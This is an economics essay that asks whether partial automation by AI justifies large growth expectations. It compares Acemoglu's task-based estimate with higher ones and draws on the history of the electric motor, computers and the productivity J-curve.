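# Does partial automation justify the expectations placed on AI? The economic case for and against AI as a general-purpose technology

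## General-purpose technology, partial automation and human-level AI: the terms of the dispute

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once required human thought, such as writing, programming, translating or reading a medical scan. Economists mostly agree that it is useful but disagree widely about how it will affect national output. Published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Part of that range reflects uncertainty about the technology, and part arises because forecasters use words like "general", "productivity" and "growth" to mean different things.

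The strongest AI systems of late 2026 can finish many software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Most firms still use AI lightly. US Census Bureau data cited by AI Frontiers in May 2026 put AI use below 10% in most sectors.

### What makes a technology general-purpose

Economists call a technology general-purpose when it spreads through most industries, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. The definition goes back to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992; published in the *Journal of Econometrics*, 1995). Electricity is the standard example, and Baily, Byrne and colleagues explain why in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025). Factories used to drive their machines from a steam engine through belts. Switching to a dynamo, wires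 and electric motors saved energy immediately. It also freed the machines from the belts, so firms could redesign the whole factory layout, a further invention that the dynamo made possible.

The definition of a general-purpose technology includes improvement because improvement keeps widening the range of uses. Jovanovic and Rousseau, who compare electricity with information technology, stress that a general-purpose technology should keep lowering its users' costs. Computer chips did this for decades, until it made sense to put them in cheap toys.

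A general-purpose technology is defined by how widely people use it, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that matches human thinking in every area. The shared word "general" makes the two easy to confuse, which is the theme of Joining Dots' *Artificial general-purpose intelligence*. The EU AI Act already separates them, because it defines a general-purpose AI model by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently and does not require human-like thought.

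A general-purpose technology and artificial general intelligence (AGI) can exist without each other. Railways and computers are general-purpose technologies without human-level intelligence. A machine that matched human thought would be AGI, but if it cost more to run than a worker's salary, or if regulators kept it out of hospitals and banks, it would not spread through the economy as a general-purpose technology must.

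For questions about output, the useful definition of human-level AI is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, asks more broadly about machines that can perform every task a human can, with robots for the physical ones. The difference matters for people whose jobs involve physical work, such as lifting, driving or nursing.

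### Jobs as bundles of tasks

AI takes over tasks, and a job consists of many tasks. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, have been the test case since 2016. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that year that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read images better than they could within five years (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025).

By early 2026, US regulators had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*. Yet US hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025, and radiologists' average pay reached $520,000, more than 48% above its 2015 level, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

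Much of the explanation is that radiologists do more than read images. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson told New Hampshire Public Radio that they perform about 27 distinct tasks. Besides reading images, they supervise scans, decide how technicians should carry them out, teach trainees, talk to the doctors who ordered the images and treat complications such as bleeding during procedures.

Estimates differ on how much of a radiologist's day is spent reading scans. Mousa relies on a study that followed staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 and put the share at 36%. Watts, describing newer research, gives about 67%. Both may be right about different people, since a hospital radiologist with trainees and one who reads scans from home have quite different jobs.

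The possible gain depends heavily on how much of the work is reading. If AI did all the reading instantly and perfectly, and people did everything else at their old speed, a reading share of 36% would mean that the same patients took 64% of the hours, so output per hour could rise by at most 56%. With a reading share of 67%, output per hour could triple. A tool that halved reading time would raise output per hour by about 22% in the first case and 50% in the second.

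Reading scans is an exposed task, meaning that AI could technically do it or speed it up, whether or not a given hospital uses AI. Partial automation is when a hospital uses AI for some tasks and people do the rest, and radiology has gone no further than this. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI at all, and most of the tools answer a single question about a single type of image.

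Human-level AI would also choose the scan, write the report and discuss it with the surgeon, but it would not necessarily sign the report. Mousa notes that many US malpractice policies now cover only interpretations that a licensed physician has reviewed. Partial automation can therefore last because AI cannot do the remaining tasks or because people will not let it, and better models remove only the first obstacle.

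In a May 2026 talk with the same title as the essay, Jones (2026) argued that automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise wages because the remaining tasks become the scarce ones, while automating every task lowers wages. The examples were radiologists for partial automation and Uber drivers for full automation.

### Labour productivity and total factor productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to labour and capital combined, so it rises only when an economy gets more output from the same total inputs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics illustrates the distinction with trench diggers and an excavator in *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?*

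Ten radiologists report 400 scans a day, or 40 each. The hospital buys software that lets eight radiologists report the same 400, or 50 each, so labour productivity rises by 25%. If the software costs as much as the two radiologists it replaced, the hospital uses as many inputs as before, and total factor productivity (TFP) is unchanged. If it costs as much as one radiologist, the hospital produces the same output with nine units of input instead of ten, and TFP rises by about 11%.

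For a whole country, the Bureau's handbook chapter *Office of Productivity and Technology* gives the link between the two measures:

growth in labour productivity ≈ growth in TFP + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour) + (labour's share × improvement in the make-up of the workforce)

If TFP grows by 1%, capital per hour grows by 3%, capital receives a third of income and the workforce does not change, labour productivity grows by 2%: 1% from TFP and 1% from capital (a third of 3%). A country that builds many data centres will therefore raise its labour productivity somewhat even if TFP does not grow.

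Forecasters do not all use the same measure. Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong of Goldman Sachs expect AI to raise *labour productivity* by 15%, as Fortune (2026) reported. The best-known low estimate, from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, is for *total factor productivity* (TFP). Part of the gap between the two estimates comes from the capital that firms will have to buy, which counts toward labour productivity growth but not TFP growth.

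### A higher level or faster growth

A level effect raises output once, while a growth effect raises the growth rate of output and keeps it higher. The two look alike over a short period, because a one-off gain of 7% that takes ten years to work through the economy adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth during those years and nothing afterwards. The table starts from an output of 100 and ordinary growth of 2% a year.

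| | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI effect | 122 | 149 | 181 |
| One-off gain of 7%, spread over the first ten years | 130 | 159 | 194 |
| Growth 0.7 points faster for good | 131 | 170 | 222 |

After ten years the two AI paths are practically the same, so even a forecaster with perfect statistics for AI's first decade could not tell which one the economy was on. Distinguishing them requires evidence about the mechanism.

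Baily and colleagues sort inventions by how they raise growth. The light bulb made nearly all work safer and easier, but the extra growth ended once every workplace had one. A general-purpose technology such as the dynamo sets off a series of such gains, each beginning before the last has run out, so it raises growth for longer. A third kind of invention, such as the compound microscope, makes research itself more productive and can raise growth for a sustained period. They find signs that generative AI, which produces text, code and images, is both a general-purpose technology and an invention that makes research more productive, but they think it is too early to say whether it will raise national productivity growth.

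Past technologies give little reason to expect AI to raise the rate of economic growth. Jones points out that US income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet arrived. But Jones also suggests that growth might have slowed without those inventions. In that case, AI could be very valuable without changing the growth rate.

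Mixing up totals and annual rates can distort comparisons between forecasts. AI Frontiers compares Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.71% productivity gain with scenarios from the University of Virginia economist Anton Korinek in which growth reaches 18%, and calls the difference 25-fold. But 0.71% is the total gain over ten years and 18% is an annual rate, so the annual figures differ by a factor closer to 250. The same confusion can make similar estimates seem to disagree. Goldman's 15% uplift, spread over a decade, is about 1.4 points a year, nearly the same as the 1.5 points a year that AI Frontiers attributes to the bank.

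### Three claims inside "the hype"

People on both sides of the debate over AI hype tend to conflate three claims: that AI will raise output substantially, that AI companies will earn back their spending, and that AI will permanently speed up economic growth. Any one of these can be true while another is false.

A technology can raise output while its investors lose money. The economist William Nordhaus estimated the share of the value of new technology that its inventors keep. For the United States between 1948 and 2001, *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) cites his estimate as 3.7%, while *Who Gains from Innovation?*, an NBER summary of the research, gives 2.2%. Either way, nearly all of the benefit went to everyone else. Britain's railway boom of the 1840s is a familiar example, in which some investors lost heavily but the country kept the railways. Krugman (2025) describes another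 boom in which the enthusiasts were right about the technology and the shares collapsed anyway.

Nordhaus also asked what could have justified the share prices of the late 1990s. If productivity growth in the "new economy" had jumped from 5% to 15% a year, and its entrepreneurs had kept 90% of the gains, an implausibly large share, their firms would have been worth about $6 trillion more, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000.

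An average over half a century may not hold for AI, because a few companies control the chips, the data and the route to customers, and they might keep an unusually large share of the gains. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) argues that, in that case, the firms that build AI applications could be overvalued even if AI succeeds as a technology. "AI companies" may therefore be too broad a group to judge as a whole.

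The reverse case, in which companies recover their money but output hardly rises, gets less attention. Suppose a hospital spends $100 on radiologists' time to read a batch of scans, and a vendor offers the same reading for $95, which covers its chips and staff and a fair return to its investors. If the radiologists find other work of equal value, the economy gains $5. Repeated across thousands of hospitals and offices, such sales make a good business but add little to output.

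The size of the investment is also weak evidence of the gains that investors expect. Takshashila Institution's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026) treats the spending as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each player's best move leaves the group worse off. A large technology firm that invests too much loses money, but one that falls behind may lose everything, so each firm spends heavily whatever the others do. They would do so even if they seriously doubted the returns.

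The claim about growth can be true or false independently of the other two. The 7% gain in the table is a lot of money, but growth afterwards returns to its earlier rate. A growth rate that is permanently 0.1 percentage points higher makes the economy only 3% larger after thirty years. Many people can use a discovery at once without using it up, so an AI system that sped up science could raise growth for everybody while its owner collected little more than a subscription fee.

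### Who holds which position

Acemoglu argues that partial automation adds little, because the tasks AI can do well make up a small part of the economy.

Baily and colleagues expect AI's benefits to come slowly, as electricity's did, while firms reorganise around it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor likewise expect its effects on work to take decades. Tawil places them among "the patient" in a map of the debate for the Carnegie Endowment.

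Jones and Christopher Tonetti, also of Stanford, argue that the large gains come only when machines do nearly all of the work, because the tasks people still have to do limit the gains from automating the rest.

Korinek also expects very large gains from near-complete automation, and assumes that AI will keep progressing from easy tasks to hard ones. The Goldman economists are harder to place because they forecast a one-off gain from partial automation, as Acemoglu does, but a far larger one.

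Acemoglu and Jones differ less about the next ten years than their reputations suggest. The title of Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) sums up its reading of Jones's essay. Acemoglu and Jones disagree about the tasks AI cannot yet do. In Acemoglu's estimate, people keep doing these tasks for the decade it covers, while Jones expects machines to take them over eventually, one at a time.

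## The case that partial automation adds little to output

Acemoglu accepted the findings of early experiments in which AI made writers and call-centre staff faster, but calculated that gains of that size would amount to only about two-thirds of one percent across the US economy over ten years. He got this figure by multiplying four numbers, so anyone who doubts it has to say which number is wrong or why multiplying them is a mistake.

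### Hulten's theorem

The calculation rests on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When an activity becomes a little cheaper, the whole economy gains the saving on that activity multiplied by the activity's share of the economy:

rise in TFP ≈ activity's share of GDP × fall in its cost

Suppose a small country produces $1,000 of goods and services a year and spends $50 of that on translation. A new tool cuts the cost of translation by 20%, so the country gets the same translation for $40. In a competitive economy, people earn roughly what their work would add elsewhere, so the people who did the other $10 of work go on to produce about $10 of other things. Output rises to about $1,010 with the same people and equipment. TFP therefore rises by about 1%, which is translation's 5% share of output multiplied by the 20% cost saving.

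A forecaster can use the theorem without knowing who buys the translation or where the translators work next. But the theorem holds only when changes are small and prices stay close to costs.

The activity's share of the economy matters as much as the size of the saving. A 20% saving on an activity that made up half of the economy would raise TFP by 10%. Making translation free would add only about 5%, unless the country then found many new uses for it.

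Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to tasks. Haskel and Corrado call this method "task accounting" and note that most forecasts of AI's effect on productivity use it. The forecasts they cite still vary widely, from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year.

### Acemoglu's four inputs

The formula for AI has four terms:

TFP gain over ten years = GDP share of exposed tasks × share of those tasks where AI pays × saving on labour cost × labour's share of the tasks' cost

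Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, traced most of the inputs to their sources.

The share of exposed tasks, weighted by GDP, is 19.9%. It comes from a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, who judged which tasks large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could speed up significantly.

Svanberg and colleagues estimated in 2024 that, at the prices of the time, AI would pay for itself in 23% of computer vision tasks at US firms. They studied computer vision, software that recognises things in images, because that field had the best information on costs. Acemoglu applied the 23% figure to every task exposed to AI.

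Acemoglu puts the saving on labour cost at 27%, the average of two results from 2023, a 40% gain in writing tasks and a 14% gain in customer service. He left out a third experiment, which found a 55.8% gain for programmers, because he considered its task too narrow.

AI saves workers' time, but a task also uses offices and equipment, which AI does not make cheaper. Labour accounts for 53.5% of the cost, so a 27% saving on labour cuts the full cost of the task by only about 14%.

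The multiplication runs as follows:

- 20% × 23% = 4.6% of tasks affected
- 27% × 53.5% = 14.4% saved on each of them
- 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66% more TFP after ten years

The April 2024 draft gave 0.71%, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), and AI Frontiers still uses that number. The whole difference between the two estimates comes from changing the labour share from 57% to 53.5%.

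GDP should rise by more than TFP, because firms will also invest in new equipment. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, reports that Acemoglu estimates a GDP increase of 1% to 1.5%.

The inputs are old for such a fast-moving field. The exposure figure and both productivity results date from 2023. The profitability figure is slightly newer but covers a different kind of AI.

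### Why Acemoglu thinks 0.66% is too high

Experimenters tend to choose tasks with a clear right answer because they need to measure the result. Acemoglu calls these tasks easy to learn, since an AI system can learn from many past cases with known outcomes. For example, a call-centre reply either solves the customer's problem or does not. Other tasks, such as deciding which of two capable employees should run a department, depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success. AI has less to learn from in those cases, so Acemoglu expects it to save less.

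Accounting for the hard tasks brings the ten-year gain below 0.53%. In the formula, this is equivalent to lowering the average saving from 27% to about 22%, as would happen if, for example, a quarter of the affected tasks were hard and AI saved only a quarter as much on them as on the others.

Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks has held up better than his numbers. In August 2026 he praised AI's progress in coding and mathematical proofs, two fields where a computer can often check the answer. That progress does not yet show how well AI will do at work that nobody can mark right or wrong, but it does suggest that the easy tasks may yield far more than 27%. That would raise the forecast even if Acemoglu is right about the hard tasks.

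### How the same formula gives 6.8%

Aghion and Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the evidence. They put exposure at 60%, the profitable share at 50%, the saving at 40% and labour's share at 57%. Multiplied together, these give 6.8% over ten years, or about 0.68 percentage points a year, which is roughly ten times Acemoglu's result.

The MIT Stone Center's tool *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two lists. The last column of the table below shows how Acemoglu's 0.66% changes if only that input changes.

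| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's result with this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP share of exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Saving on labour cost | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |
| All four | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 | 6.8% |

Exposure is the largest source of the gap, and the disagreement over it has little to do with how good AI will become. Eloundou et al. (2023) and Gmyrek et al. (2023) both assessed tasks one by one, and Gmyrek et al. found 18.5% of tasks exposed in advanced countries. Pizzinelli et al. (2023) looked at the abilities that work requires and estimated exposure at about 60% in the United States and 68% in Britain.

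Aghion and Bunel chose the 60% and assumed that a share of tasks is about the same as a share of GDP, which holds only if the exposed tasks are not concentrated in a few industries. Neither choice is unreasonable, but nearly half of the tenfold gap (measured in logarithms because it is a product of ratios) comes from how researchers defined an exposed task.

Aghion and Bunel have a better case on the profitable share. Acemoglu's 23% reflects what AI cost when Svanberg and colleagues did their study, and using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI gets no cheaper. By one estimate, the cost of computing falls by 22% a year. At that rate, computing would cost about 8% as much after ten years, and Svanberg and colleagues' projections put the profitable share at around 50%. If costs halved every year, the share would reach about 80%.

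Cheaper computing may not matter most, though. *AI Economics* (2026), which compares Acemoglu's estimate with one from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a paralegal earning $40 an hour who has a 20-minute drafting task. The AI saves five minutes, worth about $3.30. If setting it up and checking for errors takes five minutes, nothing is saved, even if the AI is free. So the 23% could stay low for a long time if people's time is the main cost of using AI, but it should rise quickly if computing is.

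Aghion and Bunel put the programming experiment back into their estimate of the saving and used 25% for customer service, where the gain grew after the first month. The three results average 40%.

Across the paper's range of plausible values, the formula gives 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. The middle estimate is close to the paper's separate estimate of 0.8 to 1.3 points, which is based on the records of electricity and computing. Like Acemoglu's estimate, it describes a level effect, meaning a one-time gain spread over some years rather than a permanent increase in the growth rate.

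Estimates from economists at the OECD fall between the two. *Miracle or Myth?* adds likely adoption rates and the links between industries, so that cheaper accounting, for example, also lowers costs for the firms that buy it. Its main estimates range from 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of TFP growth a year.

### New products, research and better machines

A product that does not exist yet has no share of the economy and no cost to cut, so the formula gives it a value of zero. Acemoglu acknowledges this. His estimate covers tasks that AI takes over and existing tasks that AI helps people do. He discusses new tasks separately and warns that some may be harmful, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation. Such tasks could raise measured GDP while leaving people worse off.

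Acemoglu's forecast leaves out the gains he most hopes for, which would come from new tasks. He told Lichtenberg that new tasks are the real way for AI to make workers more valuable. His example was podcasts, which greatly expanded the demand for news. The forecast is therefore best read as an estimate of what AI adds by making existing work cheaper.

Leaving out research is harder to defend. Suppose research makes up 3% of the economy and AI makes it 20% cheaper. The formula gives a gain of 0.6%, the same as for any other activity of that size. But cheaper research could also raise the growth rate, which a formula for one-off savings cannot capture.

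Aghion and Bunel also leave research out of their estimate, and say it may be a lower bound for that reason. They caution that an AI system can propose several million new materials, but somebody still has to make and test them. They also note that their estimate leaves out weak competition, which could make it too high. A few large firms control the data and computing power that AI depends on, and weak competition among them could hold back the newcomers who would otherwise spread the gains.

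The formula also treats automation as a single event that cuts a task's cost by a fixed percentage. Jones and Tonetti argue that most of the gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving. A firm automates a task at about the point when a machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. In Jones and Tonetti's historical data, machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people.

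In Acemoglu's forecast, labour on the affected tasks costs about 2.5% of GDP (4.6% × 53.5%). If productivity in that work grew three percentage points a year faster than before, TFP growth would rise by roughly 0.07 points a year. That is as much as Acemoglu's whole annual estimate, and it would continue after the tenth year, but it is still small because the tasks account for so little of GDP.

### Large savings and newer models

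Newer models save more time than the ones Acemoglu had evidence for, and *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) puts the new numbers straight into the formula. Its experiment on consulting, data analysis and management tasks found gains about three times as large as Acemoglu's 27%. After allowing for further progress in the models, it uses an average gain of about 175% for the decade.

A 175% productivity gain means that a worker does 2.75 times as much in an hour, so each piece of work takes 64% less time. The difference between a productivity gain and a cost saving matters little at 27% but a great deal at 175%, since a cost cannot fall by more than 100%.

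With savings this large, the gain also depends on how people respond to the lower price. Suppose translation becomes ten times cheaper. If the country wants only as much translation as before, its gain is 90% of its old translation bill. If it keeps spending the same amount, it gets ten times as much translation, and the gain is larger. The response depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When tasks are complements (an elasticity below one), the cheap task's share of spending shrinks and later improvements are worth less.

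The table applies three treatments to Acemoglu's 4.6% of tasks. It includes a tenfold speedup because Anthropic's January 2026 estimate used speedups of nine to twelve times, according to *AI Economics*.

| | 27% boost | 175% boost | Tenfold speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost entered directly as a saving | 0.7% | 4.3% | 22% |
| Country keeps spending the same share on the tasks | 0.6% | 2.5% | 5.8% |
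| Country wants no more of the tasks than before | 0.5% | 1.6% | 2.3% |

Entering a large boost directly gives absurd results. The other two rows suggest that newer models could multiply Acemoglu's estimate by three to ten without AI reaching any more of the economy. The result would still be less than 6% over a decade.

Anthropic's own estimate was higher, at 1.8 percentage points a year. It left out the profitability step because Anthropic reasoned that people who already use Claude for a task must find it worthwhile. Allowing for tasks where Claude fails and for new bottlenecks elsewhere in the work lowered the figure to between 0.7 and 1.2 points. The evidence also comes from tasks that people chose to bring to Claude, presumably the ones it does well, so a tenfold speedup on those tasks is not a good guide to the rest of a job.

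### What Acemoglu has said since

In July 2026 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Acemoglu whether the numbers needed changing. Acemoglu answered "a little bit, but not radically" (*Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*, Conversations with Tyler, 2026). He said the models had improved faster than expected since 2024, but the applications built on them that an ordinary firm could buy and use had developed more slowly.

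Acemoglu's essay *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right* (2026), which the Chinese site Huxiu translated, gives an example of a long delay between a technical advance and its benefits to consumers. In 1997 the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking could recognise speech with 95% accuracy. Consumers got almost nothing from it over the next twenty years because of company takeovers, products aimed at the wrong market and compatibility problems.

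In the same essay, Acemoglu expects AI to be able to take over less than 5% of work completely in the next ten years. The 4.6% from 2024 is a similar number, but it also counted tasks on which AI only helps people. He could be right about full replacement and still have underestimated how much work AI will speed up.

Cowen suggested that AI might add half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, roughly what the computer boom of the late 1990s added. Acemoglu said he wished that were true, but pointed out that firms had been investing in computers for about twenty years before that boom. He expects one or two years of very rapid growth between 2024 and 2034, but a modest average over the decade. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, also doubts that AI will match even the short computer boom.

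Acemoglu also said that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, might change the forecast by making applications much easier to build. If small and medium-sized firms could buy many such applications off the shelf within two or three years, that would be "a game-changer". Readers can check by about 2029 whether this has happened.

By August, Acemoglu rejected the idea that the models only produce plausible noise, but he saw little evidence of wide adoption outside coding and said that using AI still took "a lot of detailed babysitting" (Lichtenberg, *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, 2026). This is the same problem the paralegal had, and it is the best argument for a low estimate of the profitable share. In October, he called AI "potentially very important and transformative" in posts collected in Gans's *The Acemoglu-Gans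 Exchange on AI* (2026).

### How far the argument reaches

The firmest conclusion on Acemoglu's side is that impressive results on a narrow set of tasks cannot add much to national output. With a saving of 27%, AI would have to be used profitably on about 70% of all work to raise TFP by 10%. Even with the 175% boost, it would need to reach between a fifth and a quarter of all work, four or five times Acemoglu's 4.6%. Anyone who forecasts large gains from cheaper work therefore has to explain how AI will spread that far.

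The argument assumes that AI will stay as narrow as 4.6% but does not establish it, and one of the two numbers behind that figure comes from a study of what image recognition cost in 2024. Because the inputs are multiplied together, moderate errors in the same direction compound quickly. Doubling the first three, to 40%, 46% and 54%, raises the gain from 0.66% to 5.3%, which is roughly Cowen's half a point a year. None of the doubled inputs looks outlandish for the early 2030s.

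Acemoglu told Lichtenberg in June that truly huge gains from automation would require "something close to AGI". That may be right for growth like that in the most extreme case of Korinek and colleagues' *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), but it is not a reason to expect 0.66%. Tools short of human-level AI could produce Aghion and Bunel's 6.8% if they were somewhat better than those of 2023, cost much less and reached most offices.

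## The case that a general-purpose technology pays off slowly without human-level AI

A forecaster who applied Acemoglu's formula to the electric motor in 1900 would have counted the coal that factories saved by giving up steam and predicted a small gain. The large gains came in the 1920s, after manufacturers had rebuilt their factories around the motor. People who expect AI to pay off slowly rely on this history. They can accept Acemoglu's low estimate for the first decade and still expect partial automation to matter a great deal later.

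### Factories and the electric motor

The economic historian Paul David compared the dynamo and the computer in a 1990 article. Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, quotes its main findings. Edison's light bulb dates from 1879, but in 1900 only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery.

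*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes factories before they adopted electric motors. A steam engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor, and belts ran from the shafts down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. The shafts and belts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and if the engine failed, work stopped.

The first manufacturers to buy electric motors kept the shafts their steam engines had turned. A professor who visited a Connecticut textile mill in 1895 found the motors in the basement, near the steam engines they had replaced. One motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. Later, manufacturers gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. They could take the shafts down only once every machine had its own motor.

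*General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) explains that without the shafts, firms could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and place machines in the order they were used. One department could also stop for changes while the others kept working.

David argued that the delay occurred because the old factories still worked, so replacing them did not pay. Electricity from the regional utilities became cheap only after about 1914. The new designs also had to be worked out industry by industry, which required a generation of architects and engineers with experience in this work.

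Total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

Electricity was probably not the only cause of the 1920s productivity boom. David and Wright note that mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War and that Congress then kept it from resuming. Industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. These wages gave employers a strong reason to reorganise, whether or not their machines ran on electricity. The boom was also much weaker outside the factories. TFP rose by 76% in manufacturing over the decade but by about 22%, or 2% a year, in the private economy as a whole, and that figure includes gains from every other source as well as electricity.

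### Computers and Solow's remark

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that one could "see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". US labour productivity grew by 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 but by only 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology.

The gains arrived soon after David predicted they might. From about 1995 to 2004, US labour productivity grew by close to 3% a year. By then firms had the internet and online commerce as well as faster machines, and they had spent years learning to use them. Baily and colleagues count about fifty years between the basic inventions, in place by the end of the 1940s, and this surge. In 1949 one enthusiast already expected automatic typists, translators and machines that read handwriting. The US Post Office began using handwriting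 recognition seriously about half a century later.

The surge lasted roughly a decade. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Syverson, 2022) reports that labour productivity growth in Australia fell from 2.2% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.2% in 2005–2021, and that growth slowed in 27 of 32 OECD countries after 2004. Computers kept improving throughout. Jones, quoted by Conversable Economist, notes that the computing power on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times that of the best machines of the early 1970s, without a matching rise in people's productivity.

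David made the argument before the evidence came in, but one correct prediction about timing is a small sample. Both precedents are also consistent with a level effect that took several decades to start and about one decade to complete.

### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) builds on this history to explain why productivity statistics look bad at first and good later. Statisticians count a new machine as investment, but they mostly do not count the work of redesigning a firm around it, even though that work also creates something the firm will use for years.

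A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each make 10 units a year. When it starts using AI, it moves 10 of them off production for two years to redesign its processes and retrain their colleagues. The remaining 90 workers make 900 units a year, down from 1,000. The firm still employs 100 people, so measured productivity falls by 10%. This example leaves out the price of the AI itself.

The ten workers gave up 200 units of output over the two years to develop a better way of working for the firm. If statisticians counted the redesign as 200 units of output, measured productivity would not have fallen.

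In the third year everyone goes back to production, and the new processes let them make 1,050 units. Measured productivity rises 17% that year, to 5% above its starting point. The 5% figure now overstates the gain, because the firm is using an asset that nobody counted, the redesign itself. If the redesign must earn 15% a year to cover its upkeep and a normal return, 30 of the 50 extra units cover this, and the true gain is 2%.

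| | Units made | Uncounted redesign work, in units | Measured TFP | Corrected TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Each year of the redesign | 900 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Afterwards | 1,050 | 0 | 105 | 102 |

The dip and later rise in the measured column give the J-curve its name. For a whole economy, the error in the growth rate is roughly:

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth ≈ uncounted investment per dollar of counted investment × counted investment's share of output × (growth rate of investment − growth rate of the capital stock)

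Suppose that for every dollar of AI spending counted in official statistics, firms spend three that are not. If the counted spending is 1% of output, and investment grows by 30% a year while the stock of AI capital grows by 20%, measured TFP growth is too low by 0.3 percentage points. When investment grows more slowly than the stock, measured TFP growth is too high. When the two grow at the same rate, there is no error, even if firms are still spending heavily on reorganisation.

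Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer the uncounted investment from share prices because it can't be observed directly. If investors value a firm at much more than its counted assets, the difference presumably reflects uncounted ones. Earlier research by Brynjolfsson and others had found that a dollar of computer equipment was associated with as much as $11.80 of market value. Brynjolfsson and colleagues apply the method to research spending, software and hardware, and estimate that US TFP was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Software accounts for most of the effect.

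Those two numbers also show that the correction is limited. The gap widened by about 4% in thirteen years, which adds roughly 0.3 points a year to growth after 2004. US labour productivity growth fell by more than a point over the same period, so most of the slowdown was probably real.

Share prices are also a doubtful guide during an investment boom, because the method assumes that the market values firms correctly. If investors are overpaying for AI companies, the method will count the excess as hidden capital, and the evidence for the J-curve will look stronger than it is.

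### Whether AI meets the definition

The slow-payoff argument applies to AI only if AI is a general-purpose technology. Baily and colleagues checked generative AI for the three marks of such a technology, which are wide use, further inventions and continual improvement. They found the most support for continual improvement and the least for wide use.

They looked for better results from the same inputs, since a model that performs better only because its developer spent ten times as much on it does not raise productivity by itself. Through 2024, better methods halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months. Hardware also became cheaper. In 2007 a $349 Nvidia graphics chip could do 0.3 trillion calculations a second, while a $299 chip in 2024 could do 15.1 trillion, so the price of a given amount of computing fell by 24% a year for 17 years. AI's progress since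 their paper appeared in September 2025 has strengthened this part of the case.

The evidence that AI leads to further inventions is good but more mixed. Baily and colleagues point to assistants built into programming and office software, robots that take instructions from AI models, and simulated copies of production lines on which engineers can test changes. They also cite a contract-review system that JP Morgan Chase credited with saving 360,000 hours of lawyers' and loan officers' time, but the bank reported that in 2017, so it is evidence for an earlier kind of AI.

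Limited adoption by firms is the weak point in generative AI's claim to be a general-purpose technology. In 2025, most firms outside the largest corporations had not adopted it to produce their goods and services, though many of their employees were using it anyway. Baily and colleagues consider profitable use at scale the real test, and they found few examples.

None of the three marks requires human-level AI. Baily and colleagues think AI's effect on productivity can be forecast without predicting when human-level AI will arrive, and they distrust such predictions. They note that Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and economics, expected in 1960 that machines could replace people in every function of an organisation well within twenty-five years.

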